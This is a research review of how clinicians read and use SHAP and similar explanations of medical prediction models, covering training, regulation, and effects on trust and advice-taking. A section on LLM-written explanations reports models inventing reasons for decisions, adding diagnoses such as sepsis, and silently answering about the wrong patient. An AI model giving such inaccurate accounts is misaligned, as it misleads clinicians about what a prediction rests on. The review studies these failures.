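The preferred display also included more of the patient's clinical measurements, so clinicians may not have preferred it for its rules. The average clarity score was only about 3 out of 5. Yesmin and colleagues report clarity scores by case, not by display, so the results don't show whether clinicians found the preferred display clearer than the others.

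The rules also explain less of the prediction than they seem to, because they show only how the fuzzy score was calculated. The model combines that score with seven other features, and the score ranked third in importance. Access to healthcare ranked first, based on synthetic regional scores that the researchers generated and added to the dataset. Participants wanted obstetric history, gestational age and fetal measurements, none of which the model had.

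### When a language model writes the explanation

Psychiatrists like text, and so did the students and members of the public who rated it for Rago and colleagues. A language model can write more fluent text than the fixed sentences used in that study, but it may add medical information that the prediction model doesn't have.

For the invented intensive care patient with a lactate of 4.1, a faithful account would be that lactate raised the predicted risk most, followed by respiratory rate and age. A language model could easily add that these findings suggest sepsis. That may be true, but the prediction model has no feature for sepsis and no information about infection. A doctor who reads the added sentence could think that the prediction model had found evidence of an infection and count it as a second opinion.

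*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared 14 explanations by a language model with the prediction model's most important SHAP features. Thirteen pointed in the same direction as the predicted risk, and the average plausibility score was 0.67 out of 1, but half of the 14 had no overlap with the top SHAP features. The sample is very small, but it shows that an explanation can support the model's prediction without citing the features that contributed most to it.

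Giving the language model the SHAP values should help, and it lets researchers check the text against them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every language model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. The models were less reliable on the direction of a feature's effect when a value sounded bad but had lowered the predicted risk. On a credit dataset, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, and some narratives got this wrong. The researchers traced such errors to the language models' prior expectations. They also found that the language models sometimes invented a reason for an unfavourable decision when nothing in the prompt seemed to justify it.

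Two of the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, mostly handled these difficult cases correctly, so this may become less of a problem, but it is especially awkward in medicine. If a ward model lowered the predicted risk at very high lactate levels, a SHAP chart would show a surprising blue bar that might make a clinician suspicious, and a language model that "corrected" the direction of the effect would remove that warning.

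AICare provides a clinical example of an invented reason. Its developers had instructed the language model to rely strictly on the evidence it received, but a chief physician noticed that the text flagged a digestive disease when the patient's value for that feature was zero. She could catch the error because the value was available to her.

Some measures of faithfulness would not detect this kind of error. In *NEURON* (2026), a language model writes clinical narratives using retrieved reference material. The narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP contributions and scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for SHAP itself. But coverage measures only how much of the SHAP explanation is in the text. A narrative could get a perfect coverage score even if it added a diagnosis the predictive model did not use.

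*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a stricter check. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and requests corrections. This can catch a reversed direction or a wrong value, but it doesn't check causes, so "a lactate of 4.1 raised the risk because of sepsis" could still pass.

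### A chat assistant compared with a dashboard

One way to prevent a language model from misreporting SHAP values is to withhold the values from it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant for a heart disease model that works this way. When the user types a question, the language model selects which calculation to run and for which patient. The software then runs it and displays the result in a fixed template.

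The language model can still choose the wrong calculation or the wrong patient. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers later used with participants, responded exactly as required to 87% of 343 test requests. When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, it responded correctly in only 2 of 15 cases. When the user hadn't named a patient, two of the other language models sometimes defaulted to patient 0 or 1 without any notice. The clinician would then get a genuine SHAP explanation for a different patient, which could be harder to spot than a strange sentence.

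Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard that used the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Only five participants, mostly students in health subjects, provided valid data. The researchers excluded five others because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation.

Participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five got it right with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that ranked first for the whole model. The dashboard shows both rankings in adjacent panels, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one the question meant. Only five people took part, and the two questions concerned different patients, but this result is more useful than most preference ratings because it shows a specific misreading that a redesign might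 prevent.

Participants also rated the assistant as easier to use, clearer and easier to understand, typically by two points out of five. They trusted the two systems about equally. When asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini, a well-known language model, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake might judge the predictions by Gemini's reputation.

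The three participants who gave interviews all wanted the assistant and the dashboard in one tool. In written comments, participants also asked for plain explanations of abbreviations, and for clinical units and reference ranges beside the inputs. A participant in Estonian primary care pointed out that the cholesterol values were in mg/dl, while doctors there use mmol/L. General practitioners in Estonia also don't have access to one of the model's features, the number of major heart vessels visible on an X-ray with dye.

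## How much training do clinicians need, and what do the rules require?

Clinicians can read a SHAP chart without knowing how to compute a SHAP value. Judging by the mistakes people make, clinicians need to know five things: where the contributions start, what scale they are on, which outcome they point towards, why they don't measure the effect of a treatment, and what information the model lacks. A trainer can check each with one question. The questions below use the invented intensive care patient, whose four bars lead from a base value of 10% to a predicted risk of 40%.

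| What to learn | Test question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | Another patient's bars are all close to zero. What is the predicted risk? | About 10%, not zero |
| Scale | Lactate has a bar of 1.10 log-odds for two patients, one with a predicted risk of 2% and one with 40%. Did it add the same number of percentage points for both? | No, it added far more for the second |
| Direction | Another model predicts whether a breathing tube can come out safely. Lactate has a blue bar. Is that good news? | No, lactate lowered the predicted chance of success |
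| No causal reading | After treatment, the patient's lactate falls to 2. How much has the treatment lowered the patient's risk? | The chart can't show this |
| Missing information | A blood culture comes back positive. Does the 40% already reflect it? | No, the model has no such feature |

Each question has a tempting wrong answer. Small bars mean only that the patient's prediction is close to the base value, but they can look like a small risk. In the scale question, if lactate is the last feature counted, it raises one patient's predicted risk from 0.7% to 2% and the other's from 18% to 40%. In the treatment question, a clinician who enters the new lactate value and reads off the difference gets only the change in the model's prediction.

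If every question on a test were one that the chart can't answer, someone could do well by responding "can't tell" every time, so the trainer should also include questions that can be answered from the chart, such as which feature raised the prediction most. Xuan and colleagues did something similar, pairing statements that an explanation supported with statements that it didn't.

Practice is probably more useful than a longer caption. Most participants in Rago and colleagues' study misunderstood the percentages even with a note above them, whereas people in Collaris and colleagues' first experiment did better with the force plot after using another plot. But neither experiment compared practice with written instructions.

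### A few sentences or an hour

Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) tried written help in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*. Their software estimates the probability that a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, has a low quality of life. It uses three features: the patient's age at onset, the main caregiver's employment status before taking on that role, and a score for breathlessness when lying down. The first version had a force plot with a short key explaining its colours and lengths.

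Antoniadi and colleagues invited all 28 staff of an ALS clinic in Dublin to complete a survey, and eight did. None had used a clinical decision support system before. Five agreed that the display helped them understand the predictions, and three were neutral. Only three agreed that the explanation added to their trust, and two that it helped them decide what to do. The researchers conclude that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without additional verbal explanation.

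The survey only weakly supports that conclusion because it asked for opinions and didn't test whether respondents understood the plot. A neutral answer could come from someone who misread the plot, or from someone who read it correctly and thought three features were too few. One respondent did complain that the areas assessed seemed very narrow.

The team then replaced the force plot with a bar chart and described each feature's effect in words. This should help with the breathlessness score, which is easy to read backwards because 4 means no difficulty and 0 means that the patient can't sleep. But the first version described features as increasing or decreasing the probability of a low quality of life, while the second describes them as "increasing the risk" or as associated with a lower risk. A reader could easily take "increasing the risk" to mean that the caregiver's old job harmed the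 patient. The team didn't test the new version on staff, so nobody knows whether it is clearer.

In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that all 156 nurses in their study at a hospital in Taiwan attended an hour of training on using the scheduling system and interpreting SHAP values. The training was for rostering, not patient care. Afterwards, 82 of the nurses (53%) viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. Nurses who viewed them more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46, but Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look.

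The researchers suggest that the hour of training was an effective way to get staff to use the explanations. It may have been, but every nurse had the training, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also didn't test whether the nurses read the charts correctly, which they list as a gap for future research.

Staff may have misread the SHAP explanations. The SHAP values came from a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on. Separate optimisation software then drew up the roster, accounting for staffing rules, qualifications and other nurses' requests. One manager said they showed the SHAP chart to anyone who questioned an assignment. That chart can't fully explain a night shift if the software assigned it because no one else with the right qualifications was free. Yet 122 nurses reported that the explanations helped them understand their assignments, although only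 82 regularly viewed them.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to training or no training and then ask both groups the same questions about a new patient. If half of untrained clinicians answered the scale question correctly and training raised this to 70%, researchers would need about 93 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 186, is far more than the eight people in the Dublin survey but slightly fewer than the 206 clinicians in the intensive care test of SHAP displays. A second test some weeks later would show how much they remembered.

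### The British expert group and its pilot

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened a group of health professionals, regulators and data scientists to consider how clinicians should use explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops and a pilot study. The group looked at models that predict heart attack risk from synthetic patient records. The charts for individual patients came from LIME, not SHAP, so the results apply only indirectly to SHAP charts.

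The group's members had some familiarity with machine learning in healthcare and received a short tutorial, but this evidently wasn't enough for the LIME charts. The clinicians still found them hard to interpret and too slow for a busy clinical setting, although the data scientists had thought them simple.

For the pilot, the researchers recruited eight practising clinicians from outside the group and gave them a brief overview of how to interpret the explanations. Each clinician judged ten synthetic patients, five at high risk and five at low risk. The clinicians first made their own diagnosis and then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations.

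By majority view, the clinicians initially got all five high-risk patients right but only one of the low-risk patients. The network got four right in each group. The clinicians disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five. Four of those switches appear to have corrected mistakes. In the fifth, the clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis of high risk after the network wrongly predicted low risk. On these figures, the clinicians' majority view improved from six correct diagnoses to nine, compared with eight for the network.

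That is a good result overall, but the one harmful switch was the more dangerous kind, because a doctor may leave a patient untreated after a false low-risk prediction. The regulators saw it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The pilot can't show whether the explanations contributed to the improvement or the mistake, because the clinicians saw them together with the prediction and the confidence figure. Alattal and colleagues say the overview helped participants understand the outputs, but they describe no comprehension test and had no untrained group.

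One workshop case would make a good training exercise. The network classified a low-risk patient as high-risk with 97% confidence. LIME attributed this to the patient being over 75 and heavy, with a history of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease and stroke. The experts considered these reasons clinically valid, even though the prediction was wrong. Trainees who practise only on correct predictions could learn to treat sensible reasons as a sign that a prediction is correct.

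The paper recommends that training teach professionals when to rely on a system's advice and when to discard it. Clinicians in the group also wanted a concise briefing on the clinical considerations behind a system before they start using it. They were much less interested in how the algorithm works. Similarly, Antoniadi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on medical education, suggest aiming for literacy in machine learning rather than proficiency.

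### Training or a simpler chart?

The case for simplifying is that hospitals can't count on trained users. In March 2025, the MHRA held a workshop on explanations as part of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing how medical AI fits current regulation. According to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants favoured designing systems for users with minimal expertise. One participant also argued that a little knowledge can make users dangerously overconfident. Participants preferred a short summary with more detail on request and pointed out that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining.

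Good design can greatly reduce what clinicians need to learn about a display, including its base value, scale and direction. A developer can print the base value as a percentage with a plain label, give the contributions in percentage points, and make every model in the hospital predict the bad outcome so that red always means higher risk.

The remaining two lessons are harder to replace with better chart design. A line under the chart can list important information the model doesn't have, but clinicians still have to decide how much that information matters for their patient. Clinicians can also mistake a feature's contribution to the prediction for the benefit of changing that feature, however the developer draws the bars.

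Training also takes more staff time than it seems. One hour for 156 nurses is 156 hours for a single system, and the hospital has to train new staff as they arrive. If every prediction tool needs its own hour, few hospitals will keep this up. A sensible hospital would fix the display first, then hold a shorter session on causes, missing information and wrong predictions that look plausible.

Another option is to simplify the model. The British group recommends simple models where they perform comparably, and its own figures support this:

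| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of high-risk patients that the model identifies as high-risk, and specificity is the share of low-risk patients that it identifies as low-risk. The pilot used explanations to make up for the network's opacity, even though logistic regression matched or beat the network on all three measures.

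Even a simple model requires training, though, because readers of a logistic regression have to know the difference between odds and risk. In the group's logistic regression, a history of angina or heart attack multiplied the odds of the predicted heart attack by 53. For a patient who would otherwise have a 2% risk, this means a risk of about 52%, which is 26 times as high, not 53.

### European law

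The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems as they stood on 27 July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, correctly interpret its output, and disregard or override it. For interpretation, the article mentions the available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account. It does not require a contribution chart or a minimum number of training hours.

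So the standard concerns what people can do with the system. A provider that adds a waterfall plot has supplied an interpretation tool, but if most of the ward misreads the plot, it is poor evidence that clinicians can interpret the output correctly. *Article 14* doesn't require a comprehension test. An online compliance guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, recommends testing explanation tools with the people who will oversee the system, and five questions like those above would be an easy way to start.

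Staff competence is mainly the hospital's responsibility. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires any organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight of that system to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". *Article 14* uses the same phrase only for biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match.

There is also a general duty on AI literacy, which applies to other AI systems too. It originally required providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakens this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, partly because the old duty burdened smaller enterprises. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means,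 not a purely voluntary one, so a hospital must make an effort but doesn't have to guarantee the result.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. The requirements for medical devices could also become narrower, because the new regulation's recitals provide for the European Commission to limit particular requirements where existing product law protects people equally well.

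### American and British rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One of several conditions is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance on decision support software. Developers can still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, but the FDA may then regulate it as a medical device.

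A SHAP chart by itself probably gives a clinician too little information for an independent review. The intensive care patient's doctor can see that lactate contributed 1.10 log-odds, but can't tell from the chart why a lactate of 4.1 adds that much or how often the model is wrong about similar patients. A published points score is easier to check, because the doctor can look up the points for each finding, add them and compare the total with the evidence behind the score.

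The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada have also issued joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada publish transparency guidance*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes them as best practice. The principles define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain a device's logic to a user. By this definition, the same SHAP chart could make a model explainable to a data scientist but not to a nurse.

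In the UK, AI software with a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring counts as a medical device, but the AI Airlock's advice on explanations is not binding. The workshop report states that it is not formal MHRA policy, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) has a similar disclaimer. Workshop participants recommended that the MHRA consider separate explainability criteria for different groups of users, and suggested a standard template for manufacturers' written explanations of how their systems reach decisions. The programme's second phase, which included seven AI technologies, ended in March 2026, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

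## Do the plots raise trust and acceptance of advice?

To find out what a contribution chart adds, researchers have to compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus the chart. The hypoxaemia and AICare studies didn't make this comparison. Three 2023 studies of clinicians did, and none found a clear gain in trust or acceptance. A 2022 study found that healthcare workers followed advice more closely when it came with an explanation, but the explanation wasn't a contribution chart.

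### Weight of advice

One measure of acceptance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the model predicts 60%, and the doctor settles on 40%. The doctor has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points between the first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the model and 1 if the doctor had adopted its figure.

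Giving the advice more weight helps only if the advice is right. If the patient's true risk is 60%, moving the estimate from 20% to 40% cuts the doctor's error from 40 points to 20. If the true risk is 10%, the same move raises the error from 10 points to 30. If a persuasive chart then increased the weight to 0.75, the final estimate would be 50%, and the error would fall to 10 points in the first case and rise to 40 in the second.

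The formula also ignores direction, so a doctor who lowered an estimate from 20% to 0% after seeing advice of 60% would score 0.5 despite moving away from the advice. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

Weight of advice is more informative than the rate at which clinicians agree with a model, because a clinician who had already reached the same conclusion agrees without being influenced. Campagner et al. (2026) studied four medical tasks, including reading MRI scans and X-rays. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the systems' influence on decision quality varied considerably between tasks.

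### A COVID-19 tool with and without the chart

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2023) tested CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1 and admission above 1.

Each of the 23 participants first judged five invented patients using only the recommendation and the score, shown on a coloured bar. They then judged five others for whom they also saw a bar chart of SHAP values and a scatter plot that placed the patient among earlier patients with known outcomes. After each set, participants answered the same questions about CORONET.

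The additions made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or understanding, or to participants' willingness to use CORONET in practice. But many individual ratings did change. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Rating with the explanation added | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Help in making safe decisions | 6 | 11 | 6 |
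| Help when unsure what to do | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Reassurance when CORONET agrees | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Understanding of wrong recommendations | 6 | 13 | 4 |

Some of these changes in ratings are probably noise, since people seldom answer a rating scale identically twice. The most promising result was for cases in which participants felt unsure. Twelve found CORONET more helpful with the explanation and five found it less helpful, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

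The study's design makes it hard to attribute the result to the SHAP chart. Everyone saw the explanation in the second half, so practice or boredom could have hidden or created an effect. The scatter plot also showed some of CORONET's past mistakes, including patients who died although their scores were below the threshold for admission. Seeing those mistakes could reasonably have lowered trust while the SHAP bars raised it.

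Before seeing any cases, 20 of the 23 participants said they were interested in knowing which features contributed to a recommendation. 22 wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was, which CORONET doesn't report. Despite this interest, showing the feature contributions didn't measurably increase trust.

### General practitioners and QCancer

By 2022, cancer risk calculators had been available to general practitioners (GPs) in England for almost a decade, but few GPs used them. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) asked 157 GPs to judge 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. Only 28 of the GPs ever used a calculator in their own practice.

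For each case, the GPs estimated the patient's risk and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw QCancer's estimate, without being told the algorithm's name, and could revise both answers.

The advice changed the GPs' estimates much more than their decisions. On average, they moved their estimates about 10 percentage points towards QCancer's. Their inclination to refer changed in 26% of responses, but they switched completely between referring and not referring in only 3%. GPs were likely or very likely to refer in 69% of responses before seeing the advice and 68% afterwards.

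Part of the explanation for this lies in the responses where GPs became less inclined to refer. Their average estimate in these responses fell from 22.6% to 7.6%, while QCancer's average was 3.5%. These averages imply a weight of advice of about 0.8. But 7.6% is still well above the 3% threshold in British referral guidance, so a GP could accept most of the advice and still have good reason to refer.

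GPs were also more likely to change their inclination to refer when QCancer's risk estimate was higher than their own. The odds of a change were about three times as high as when it was lower. This caution is sensible, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary referral.

A later study, *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (2025), asked GPs directly how they weighed harms and benefits. Their referrals depended on this weighing as well as on the risk, and an algorithm's advice did not remove its influence. So even if a chart convinced a GP that a patient's risk was 2%, the GP might still refer.

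Overall, the advice improved decisions slightly. The share that fitted the 3% threshold rose from 63% to 68%, counting "uncertain" answers as inappropriate. The GPs also seem to have learned from seeing QCancer's figures repeatedly. Their initial estimates, made before they saw the advice for each case, were 1.6 percentage points closer to QCancer's in the second session than in the first.

Kostopoulou and colleagues also tested whether background information made the advice more persuasive. About half of the GPs read a description of how the algorithm was developed and how well it distinguished patients with cancer from those without. Of these 80 GPs, 72 said they would definitely or probably trust its estimates. The description had no detectable effect on referral decisions, but at the end of the study the GPs who had read it were about a third of a point more positive about the algorithm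 on a seven-point scale.

The same team used this description in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, which measured how much weight GPs gave an algorithm's advice. On average, they weighted its estimates and their own equally. Equal weighting is a good strategy if both are equally accurate and make independent errors, but GPs should give the algorithm more weight if it is clearly better.

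The description covered the algorithm as a whole and didn't explain individual predictions. A follow-up study by Pálfi and colleagues (2023) added a contribution chart. According to Rago and colleagues, the chart showed the relative weights of the features in each prediction, based on the model's regression coefficients. The chart didn't improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice.

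Pálfi and colleagues suspected that the GPs had trouble understanding the chart. That is plausible, since many of the medical students Rago's team later tested couldn't identify what the percentages on such charts meant. But the GPs may instead have understood the chart and learned little from it. They already know that rectal bleeding and weight loss can be signs of bowel cancer. They are much worse at estimating the risk, which they overestimated in 70% of responses in the 2022 study. The prediction gives them that estimate, while the chart mostly lists findings they have just read.

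### Prescribing in intensive care

In the third comparison, a 2023 study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, intensive care doctors made prescribing decisions about written cases. Rago and colleagues report that an explanation based on feature contributions had no benefit over the prediction alone. How well the doctors said they understood the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

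A contribution chart may be even less useful for dosing than for diagnosis, because the doctor mainly needs to know whether this patient will do better on a different dose, which contributions don't measure.

### An explanation that did change estimates

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, recruited healthcare workers online through Prolific. The 28 participants in the analysis included 20 nurses and five doctors. They read a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw advice from a neural network called Doctor AI and estimated again. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the advice alone and once with an explanation as well.

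The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a statistically significant difference. Doctor AI predicted a heart attack for both patients, so its advice always counted as 100%. At these medians, someone whose initial estimate was 40% would have stayed at 40% after seeing the advice alone and moved to about 59% after seeing the explanation as well.

This is a large effect, but it came from a different kind of display. The explanation used blue for past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and yellow for missing diagnoses that would have changed it, with a short written summary. It had no bars to add up and no base value, so the result isn't direct evidence about SHAP charts.

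Without an explanation, Doctor AI's advice was also unusually bare. It predicted that a heart attack would happen but gave no probability, and just over half of the participants asked for an explanation. One nurse called the display too simple. CORONET's users, by contrast, had a graded score and clear thresholds even without the SHAP chart. An explanation probably makes more difference when the prediction alone gives little information.

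Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom the advice was correct, so participants who moved towards the advice also moved closer to the correct answer. The study didn't test whether the explanation would have made wrong advice equally persuasive.

Participants didn't report more trust in the system when it gave an explanation. Their confidence in their estimates and their intention to use the system didn't change significantly either. Many found the explanation unsatisfactory, and one doctor wrote that it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process". If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that the explanation had no effect.

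### Newer studies and the overall pattern

A 2025 experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians tested explanations for a system that advises on blood products before surgery. Barbu and colleagues report that clinician-friendly explanations scored higher than SHAP charts on acceptance, trust and usability.

The sample is relatively large for the field, and the result suggests that SHAP's standard charts are a poor choice for a hospital that wants clinicians to accept a system's advice. But the result only shows that another display scored higher than a SHAP chart, not that the SHAP chart was better than no chart.

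*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally improved trust and confidence in diagnoses but often also increased cognitive load, the mental effort of using the system. Some explanations didn't fit the way clinicians reason.

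Their summary table lists clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Among the 12 studies that used SHAP, perceptions were positive in eight and neutral in four.

The survey's results are more favourable than those of the direct comparisons, partly because it combines very different kinds of evidence. Clinicians in a focus group may like a system as a whole, including its predictions, without ever seeing it with the explanation removed. The 31 studies also don't include the CORONET study, Nagendran's prescribing study or the experiment with Doctor AI. The survey is good evidence that clinicians tend to respond well to systems with explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations cause that response.

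Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jung and others in which clinicians' judgements moved partway towards an intensive care model's after they saw SHAP explanations. In a 2021 cardiology study by Matthiesen and others, LIME explanations increased clinicians' confidence but didn't change their decisions. Greater confidence without a change in decisions may simply mean that the explanation reassured clinicians about what they already planned to do.

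Studies of other explanations have also had mixed results. Rago and colleagues cite 2024 work in which interactive explanations based on examples increased health professionals' trust and made their decisions more accurate. In another 2024 study they cite, contribution charts and written counterfactuals did not reduce physicians' uncertainty about heart disease diagnoses as much as the physicians had expected.

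### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The results conflict partly because trust and reliance can change separately. The Doctor AI explanation changed people's estimates but not their stated trust. The description of QCancer improved GPs' attitudes without a detectable effect on their decisions. Whether each explanation seemed to work would therefore have depended on which outcome the researchers measured.

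In a larger study, on images of skin lesions, Barbu and colleagues found that stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance among 223 dermatologists. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, so trust ratings carry some information about reliance but leave most of the variation unexplained.

Questionnaires usually cover a system in general, but how much a doctor relies on it also depends on the patient and on how firm the doctor's own opinion is. This is a good reason to record decisions case by case.

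### When the chart confirms or contradicts a clinician

A chart also lets clinicians compare the model's reasons with their own. For the invented intensive care patient, the longest bar is for lactate. A doctor who was already worried about the lactate may trust the 40% prediction more after seeing the chart. A colleague who is worried about a painful, rigid abdomen will notice that the model has no feature for it and may trust the prediction less. If the two reactions are equally strong, average trust doesn't change, even though the chart affected both doctors.

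This could explain some of the opposing changes in the CORONET ratings. Eight participants felt less reassured by CORONET agreeing with them when they also saw its explanation. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have differed from the participants' own assessments and made them less certain.

Decision times are consistent with this idea:

| Median time per case | Score alone | Score with explanation |
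|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with CORONET | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant disagreed with CORONET | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The time saved when participants agreed was statistically significant, but the extra time when they disagreed was not. Wysocki's team sees the faster agreement as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing view. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, since the cases with explanations came last. But it wouldn't explain why disagreement took longer, if that difference is real.

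In an earlier study by Kumar and others, also covered in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues, physicians named the most important features in sepsis cases before seeing LIME's explanations. They agreed with the model's prediction in 87% of cases, but LIME's explanation matched at least two of their features in only 69%. Inconsistencies in LIME's explanations limited the physicians' trust.

Clinicians have good reason to compare the factors behind a model's prediction with their own reasoning, but a prediction can be wrong even when those factors are familiar, as in the British expert group's workshop case. If clinicians trust a prediction more whenever the longest bars match their expectations, a chart will increase trust most when it shows them little they didn't already know.

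### Experience and individual differences

Less experienced clinicians often take more notice of advice. In the CORONET study, those with less expertise tended to find the tool more helpful. Participants in the Doctor AI study who were less familiar with judging heart attack risk moved further towards its advice, with a correlation of −0.58. Inclination to refer changed more among GPs who were less confident about assessing possible cancer.

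However, all three results were for advice without an explanation. They help to explain why a study of nurses might find more acceptance than a study of consultants, but they don't show that contribution charts help junior staff more. The charts could instead have more effect on senior doctors, because a junior doctor who already adopts most of the model's estimate can't move much closer to it, while a senior doctor who ignores the estimate might respond to a good reason.

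Experience doesn't reliably keep clinicians from using explanations poorly either. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2024 neurology study by Gombolay and others that compared several kinds of explanation, including feature importance. Clinicians with more neurology experience performed worse, and so did those who found the explanations clearer.

Even clinicians doing the same job vary a great deal in how they use advice, so the same chart could influence some and be irrelevant to others. In a 2023 study by Sivaraman and others, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a system that recommended sepsis treatments and explained its recommendations with SHAP. Some ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, some considered them alongside their own assessment, and some accepted parts of a recommendation and rejected the rest.

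The clearest evidence of individual differences comes from medical imaging. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) tested ten sonographers on estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation based on prototypes, which are example images that the model uses for comparison.

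| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Sonographer alone | 23.5 days |
| With prediction | 15.7 days |
| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced the sonographers' error by almost eight days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with it than without it. The explanations increased the sonographers' confidence but did not significantly affect their trust in the model or their reliance on it. These explanations were prototype images, which are very different from SHAP charts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the study shows that some clinicians can do worse even when the average improves slightly.

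Differences this large make small studies unreliable. Suppose the weight of advice varies among clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.4, and researchers randomly assign them to see a prediction with or without a chart. They would need about 250 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1. With 25 in each group, they could reliably detect only an increase of about 0.3 or more, roughly the difference in the Doctor AI experiment. Researchers need fewer clinicians if each one judges many cases both with and without the chart, in random order.

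## Do the plots help clinicians notice a wrong prediction?

Unlike a risk figure alone, a contribution chart shows a clinician how far each feature moved the prediction and, if the developer prints them, the values the model received. The hope is that a clinician who sees something wrong in either will reject a bad prediction. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps this requires. A user receives unsafe advice with an explanation, notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it to justify the advice, and therefore rejects the advice. This can fail if the chart shows no sign of the fault, or if the clinician misses the sign or follows the advice anyway.

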